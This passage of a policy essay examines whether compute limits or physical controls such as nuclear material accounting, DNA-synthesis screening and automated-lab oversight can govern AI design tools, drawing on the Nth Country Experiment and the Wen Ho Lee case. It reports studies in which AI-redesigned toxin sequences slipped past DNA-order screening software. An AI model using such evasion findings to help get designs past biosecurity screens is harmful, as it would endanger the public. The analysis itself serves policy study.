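A user can also often get a better model without doing most of the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it originally. For Evo 2 that would be under 2.2 × 10^22 operations, less than a quarter of the revoked biological threshold. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem.

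Choosing training data more carefully may also reduce the computing needed. In *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) selected the most useful training examples for models of RNA and proteins. Their selections gave better results than random samples ten times as large. They didn't compare their selections with the complete collections, so the study doesn't show that a tenth of the data can replace all of it. But the result suggests that many biological sequences add little, so a developer could probably match some existing models with much less computing.

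For reasons like these, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone to decide which models to regulate. It finds that training compute predicts risk poorly, and that different types of model use vastly different amounts of it. It also acknowledges that the measure is fairly easy to calculate, available before training begins and possible for outsiders to check, which are the same advantages that made MTOPS attractive.

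### Measuring what a hazardous task needs

Better estimates of minimum requirements could settle much of this disagreement. Goodman and colleagues had to ask engineers to guess, but for a design tool researchers can measure the minimum by experiment. They would choose a specific task and a standard for success, give capable teams different amounts of computing power, and find the smallest amount with which a team succeeds. That amount should include the computing used for the search as well as any training, and teams should be free to start from any model they can download, as a real user would.

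*Small models, big threats* (2026) measured the computing power that several harmful campaigns using AI-generated content would need, and found that they fell within existing limits. For comparison, it also measured ordinary academic and commercial work. The computing power used for a single biomedical research experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic text, images or speech. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop the experiment.

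Goodman and colleagues warned of this outcome in 1995. They wanted a threshold with most of the dangerous applications above it and most of the computers people buy below it, but cautioned that there might not be one. Measurements could show which hazardous design tasks have such a threshold and which, like the one in the drug-discovery experiment, almost certainly don't.

The measurements would be harder to make in biology than in most fields. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological capabilities are harder to observe and measure than the ability to attack computers, where experts had a clearer idea of what to look for. Testing a real biological hazard could also create one. Public researchers would have to use harmless substitute tasks, such as designing an enzyme for laundry detergent, and leave the hazardous tasks to government laboratories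 that could keep the designs secret. A substitute might be easier or harder than the task it stands for, so the laboratories would need to compare the two for at least a few pairs.

They would also need to repeat the work. Suppose that a task requires 10^24 operations today and the government sets a limit at 10^23. If better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of 2.5 each year, as in Karpathy's GPT-2 example, it will fall to the limit in

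log(10) / log(2.5) ≈ 2.5 years.

A government that learned this in advance could decide whether two and a half years was enough to justify the limit, and start preparing its replacement.

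## How far does a design program carry its user?

However little computing a search takes, a design tool produces only a description. The user still has to obtain the materials, make the thing and test whether it works. If those steps are hard, a government could control materials, equipment and testing instead of computers, programs and users. But controls that apply only after the design stage may come too late if the remaining steps are easy.

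In 1999 and 2000, American weapons scientists argued in court over how much a copy of their codes would help another country, which the judge had to consider. Researchers have begun to use laboratory results to answer how much AI protein design programs help their users.

### Materials and equipment

John Richter, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos for 40 years, compared the input files for American weapons to part of a recipe, and said the cook also needs an adequate kitchen, all the ingredients and considerable skill. He told the Senate that someone who can already broil a steak has little reason to attempt Chateaubriand from incomplete instructions (Richter, 2000, *Opening Statement of Dr. John Richter*).

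Supporters of physical controls can add that facilities and materials can't be copied the way a program can. A control on materials also works the same way whether the design came from a spy, a textbook or an AI model, so better algorithms and faster chips don't make it obsolete. And it doesn't affect most scientists and engineers, because they never handle those materials.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check a plant's nuclear material by subtraction:

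unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200, ships 150 and counts 549 at the end has 1 kilogram unaccounted for. Measurement errors can create a small discrepancy where nothing was taken, or hide a small theft, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. This accounting can't detect the copying of a program, because the original stays where it was.

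The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires countries to declare listed chemicals above certain quantities and open them to inspection. It also bans making any toxic chemical for use as a weapon. A toxic molecule that an AI tool had just invented would therefore be illegal as a weapon even if it were not on any list, but inspectors would not know to look for it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

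The best evidence that design can be the easy part comes from an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory. In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. It wanted to learn what an unspecified "Nth country" could design without access to secrets. A third physicist joined in March 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966.

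According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, the physicists could use the open literature and get unclassified computing and technical help. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expressions would give anything away. They finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

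The plutonium would have been much harder to get than the design. In an appendix to the experiment's report, plutonium is the major expense, at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, including the salaries of several hundred people. If "several hundred" means 300, one year of production would have taken 100 times as much labour as the design.

This strongly supports controlling materials, but the experiment had an unusually good team. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a nuclear-history blog post, is more sceptical, and suggests that the outcome could have been different with three more advanced physicists who had relevant experience and some knowledge of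 engineering and chemistry. Its author calls this a hunch. Nobody built the device, and the Nuclear Museum says it is unclear whether the design would have worked, because censors removed so much from the published report.

The result also applies only to a first-generation weapon. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. The National Security Archive calls access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to proliferation, but still finds it hard to fault the government for specially protecting design information.

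### The tapes that Wen Ho Lee made

The Livermore physicists had to work without the weapons laboratories' secret files, whereas the Los Alamos scientist copied a large collection of them in the 1990s.

Wen Ho Lee, an engineer in the laboratory's weapons design division, moved files from the secure part of its computer system to an open part in 1993 and 1994 and copied them onto portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997.

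The files were equivalent to about 400,000 pages. Reno and Freeh said the files included source codes, input files giving the exact dimensions of American weapons, and data from real nuclear tests. Some of the codes had two versions, one for Cray supercomputers and one for less powerful machines, so limiting supercomputer exports would not have stopped a foreign recipient from running them. Investigators could not find seven of the ten tapes. The FBI found no direct evidence that Lee had passed classified information to a foreign government.

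Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee with 59 counts in December 1999. At a hearing three days later, Stephen Younger, who directed nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that the codes, their data and the input files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. He added that the recipient would also need someone who knew how to use them.

Harold Agnew, who had run Los Alamos from 1970 to 1979, disagreed. He wrote in *Declaration of Dr. Harold M. Agnew* that the codes would have "little or no effect whatsoever" on the nuclear balance if China got them. China and the former Soviet Union had developed codes suited to their own materials, designs and factories, and had tested the resulting weapons. He believed no country would stockpile a weapon that was based on another country's codes or that it had not tested. He also thought Los Alamos had revised most of the codes since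 designing its existing weapons, so a foreign government could not assume that these were the versions used for the tested designs.

Richter went further and testified that perhaps 99 percent of the information was already public, as Broad (2000) reported in *Are There Any Nuclear Secrets Left to Steal?* Even if that is right, 1 percent of 400,000 pages is 4,000 pages, and they could be the ones that matter. Richter also told the Senate that the codes were only slightly classified, because they describe physics that goes back as far as the 17th century, but that the input files were "truly classified". By his account, the most sensitive files were descriptions of particular weapons rather than programs.

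The government objected that the defence's experts had conceded they had not reviewed the tapes. The objection weakens the 99 percent estimate, which depends on what was on the tapes. It weakens Agnew's argument less, because he relied mostly on what other countries already had.

### What the experts disagreed about

The scientists disagreed partly because they had different users in mind. The table also includes evidence from Walter Goad, a retired Los Alamos scientist, and Paul Robinson, who ran Sandia, another weapons laboratory.

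| Expert | What the files were worth | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | Could change the global strategic balance | Anyone hostile with a skilled user |
| Robinson | Contained everything needed for a working thermonuclear weapon, though building one is hard | Anyone able to build it |
| Agnew | Little or no effect | China or another nuclear power |
| Goad | Marginal | Only a group already deep in weapons design |
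| Richter | No global effect, but a possible regional one | A country in a regional rivalry |

Agnew's main reason does not apply to a newcomer, which would have no codes or tests of its own. Goad answered that a newcomer could not use the files. If both were right, the files would have been most useful to a country with experienced designers but few tests. India and Pakistan were in that position in 2000, which would fit Richter's concern about a regional balance. But Richter also doubted that any country would use the files to build a bomb, partly because of the economic and technical obstacles.

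The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Memorandum Opinion* (2000) decided only whether Lee could await trial outside jail, so it did not settle any of this. To keep him there, the government had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would make the community reasonably safe. Judge James Parker found the scientists on both sides credible and their opinions "radically divergent". He concluded that it was no longer indisputable that the tapes held the "crown jewels" of the weapons programme, but he did not find them worthless.

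No jury heard the evidence either, because on 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping a tape of national defence information, and the government agreed to drop the other 58. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records an agreed sentence of 278 days, which he had already served, and no fine. Lee swore that he had never let any unauthorised person have the tapes. Reno and Freeh defended the deal as the best chance of finding out what had happened to the tapes, and they feared that a trial would expose nuclear secrets.

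Parker apologised to Lee for the conditions of his detention. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) criticised every agency involved, but agreed with the government that the secrets were extremely sensitive. It also noted that the government had waited from March to December 1999 to arrest a man it then described as a grave danger.

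### Codes without test data

Both sides attached great importance to nuclear tests. In *Lee's Free, But Mystery Remains*, Wise reported that intelligence officials considered the codes useful only in combination with test data, and he wrote that Lee had not copied that data. An expert told him that "one without the other is worthless". The same month, Reno and Freeh, who could draw on a forensic examination of the files, contradicted Wise's claim about what Lee had copied. They stated that the tapes included data from real tests and that the 1997 tape held the most up-to-date of that data.

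A harmless example shows why test data matter so much and why they don't carry over to new designs. Suppose that a car's braking distance in metres is its speed in kilometres per hour, squared and divided by 200. An engineer who doesn't know this measures 8 metres at 40 kilometres per hour and 12.5 metres at 50, and draws a straight line through the two points:

distance = 8 + 0.45 × (speed − 40)

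At 45 kilometres per hour the line gives 10.25 metres, about 1 percent too much. At 100 it gives 35 metres, but the car needs 50. The measurements made the line accurate near the tested speeds, but the engineer would have had no warning of how badly it failed at other speeds.

Weapons codes have the same weakness. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) found that the codes behind the current American stockpile still rely heavily on calibration with underground test data. They are "not predictive outside the range of the data", and may not be valid if a weapon's design, manufacture or even age changes. Small errors early in the process can produce large errors in the predicted explosion. Designers could use the early codes to study small changes to a tested weapon, but not very different designs.

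This supports Agnew's argument about rivals with their own designs, since American calibration would not fit those designs. It also limits what a newcomer could do. The input files described tested weapons, so a newcomer could in principle stay within the range of the data by copying one of those weapons exactly. But its factories would introduce differences, and it would have no tests of its own to show whether they mattered.

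More powerful computers can reduce this dependence without removing it. The National Academies expect finer simulations to be more predictive, but say that some of the physics is still not fully understood and that simulating all of it in full detail is out of reach. Even the country with the most test data and some of the fastest computers therefore still needs experiments.

### How many AI designs work

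Like a weapons code, a protein-design tool is less reliable for designs that differ greatly from the data used to develop it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that laboratory testing is still needed to find out whether a designed protein or molecule works.

Success rates vary widely with the task. In August 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 10 to 100 percent of the proteins designed with their program BindCraft attached as intended, depending on the target. The MIT group behind BoltzGen obtained proteins that attached strongly to six of nine unfamiliar targets. Designing a whole working organism is harder. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that about 300 AI-designed genomes for a kind of virus that infects only bacteria yielded 16 working viruses, or roughly 5 percent.

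It is also easier to design a protein that attaches to a target than one that does a job such as speeding up a chemical reaction. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to rewrite the sequences of harmless proteins that stood in for dangerous ones, then made the new versions and measured their activity. A rewritten protein could have the right predicted structure without keeping the original's activity. The researchers concluded that current tools could not reliably preserve a protein's activity while also disguising it from the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They added that testing the designs took considerable time, skill and money.

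A low success rate does not stop a user who can afford many attempts. If each design works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A detergent company that wants a 95 percent chance of getting a working enzyme would have to make and test about 3,000 designs if one in a thousand works, 59 if 5 percent work, and 5 if half work. The success rate therefore determines how large a laboratory the user needs, and a small group with a bad tool may not have one large enough.

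The laboratory work also takes practical skill, which neither a code nor a design file supplies. Frank similarly argued, in discussing the Nth Country Experiment, that even stolen blueprints would convey much less than people thought after the Second World War. Goodman and colleagues called the experience of American specialists in military computing a strategic asset, "not easily duplicated abroad".

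*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI chatbots could make up for a lack of such skill. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with both the internet and chatbots. Only 5.2 percent of the chatbot group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like. The study concluded that high scores on written tests may overstate how much the models help in the laboratory. It did not test design tools, and because its chatbots dated from mid-2025, the result may understate what current ones can do.

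### Screening DNA orders

Most protein designs exist only on a computer until somebody makes the corresponding DNA, and many laboratories order it from a supplier. This gives governments a physical step to control. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering anything the software flags.

AI tools can weaken the first check by designing a protein similar in shape to a dangerous one but different in sequence. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, an October 2025 study by a Microsoft-led group, found that existing software could not reliably detect such redesigned sequences. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, most of the redesigned toxins might have escaped detection. The group spent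 ten months developing a patch with others in the field and distributed it to suppliers around the world before publishing.

Garcia de Jesus reported in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that the patched software still missed about 3 percent of the variants. The researchers had worked entirely on computers, so nobody knew how many of the variants would have functioned. Laboratory tests by Ikonomova and colleagues suggest that sequences different enough to escape the software are often too different to work.

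A low success rate in the laboratory makes the screen more effective, because the user has to order more designs. If the software misses each design with a probability of 3 percent, independently of the others, the chance that two both get through is

0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. Similar designs may well escape together, so the real chance is probably higher.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested whether four patched programs could recognise redesigned genes in pieces. Two detected the pieces robustly without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than the originals. The researchers had chosen designs that at least three of the four programs had already flagged when whole, so the test did not cover the designs that had escaped before. They expect this kind of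 screening to fail if AI tools can one day design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly suggests that screening may keep the most dangerous agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that better protein design will gradually undermine it. *Beyond sequence similarity* discusses replacing sequence comparison with predictions of what a sequence does. Wittmann and colleagues report that no system that does this is ready for routine use.

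A more immediate weakness is that some suppliers don't screen. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation on screening. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* finds that adoption is still limited and that cost is a major barrier. Yet it cites an estimate of only £0.95 for checking the customer behind a gene-length order. CoCom's members faced the same problem with computers. *Closing the implementation gap* proposes common rules for the European Union, where a supplier that pays for screening would otherwise compete with suppliers that don't.

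DNA is much harder to control than plutonium. Suppliers ship it every day to thousands of laboratories, almost all of them honest. James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Many chemicals are just as common, and a forger can buy pigments for a matching ink at an art shop. The argument for physical controls is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and weakens as the materials become more common. The drug-discovery experiment did not establish how hard it would be to make newly designed toxic molecules.

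### Automated laboratories

People who want controls earlier in the process reply that the gap between a design and a working product is shrinking. Better predictions mean fewer failed designs, and automated laboratories can test the rest faster and with less skill from the customer.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein and reduced the production cost by 40 percent. The model proposed the experiments, and robots did most of the work.

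Suppose the detergent company needs ten rounds of design and testing, and each round takes 30 days to design and 60 days to make and test. The project takes 900 days. A design tool that cuts each design to one day reduces this to 610 days. If an automated laboratory then cuts making and testing to five days per round, the project takes 60 days. In this example, the automated laboratory saves almost twice as much time as the design tool.

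But an automated laboratory is a physical place with an owner, customers and records. The owner could screen customers' orders, much as a DNA supplier does, and would also see the test results. So although automation weakens the protection provided by the difficulty of the work, it gives governments a new place to apply controls. Such controls would help less if the equipment became cheap enough to buy and run privately.

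### A trial to measure the gap

Researchers could measure how far a design tool carries its user by asking teams to carry out a harmless task from start to finish, such as producing an enzyme that removes stains in cold water. They would assign teams at random to four groups: one with ordinary software and an ordinary laboratory, one with an AI design tool, one with an automated laboratory, and one with both. Each group should include novices and experienced biologists. A separate laboratory would test the finished enzymes without knowing who made them.

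The organisers would record the share of teams that succeeded, the time and money they spent, how many designs they made, and where the unsuccessful teams got stuck. The test proteins that Ikonomova and colleagues offer as a benchmark could provide a second task. The trial would not serve its purpose if the organisers counted only designs that look convincing on a computer.

It would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 15 percent, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

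7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)^2 ≈ 137 teams.

The trial with novices had about 77 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an improvement of that size. Four groups of 137 would be expensive, but the organisers could use fewer people if they chose a task that more teams could complete.

If the design tool helped teams in ordinary laboratories, the case for controlling the tool itself would be stronger. If it helped only teams with automated laboratories, a government would probably do better to control those laboratories first. The organisers would have to repeat the trial as the tool and the laboratories improved.
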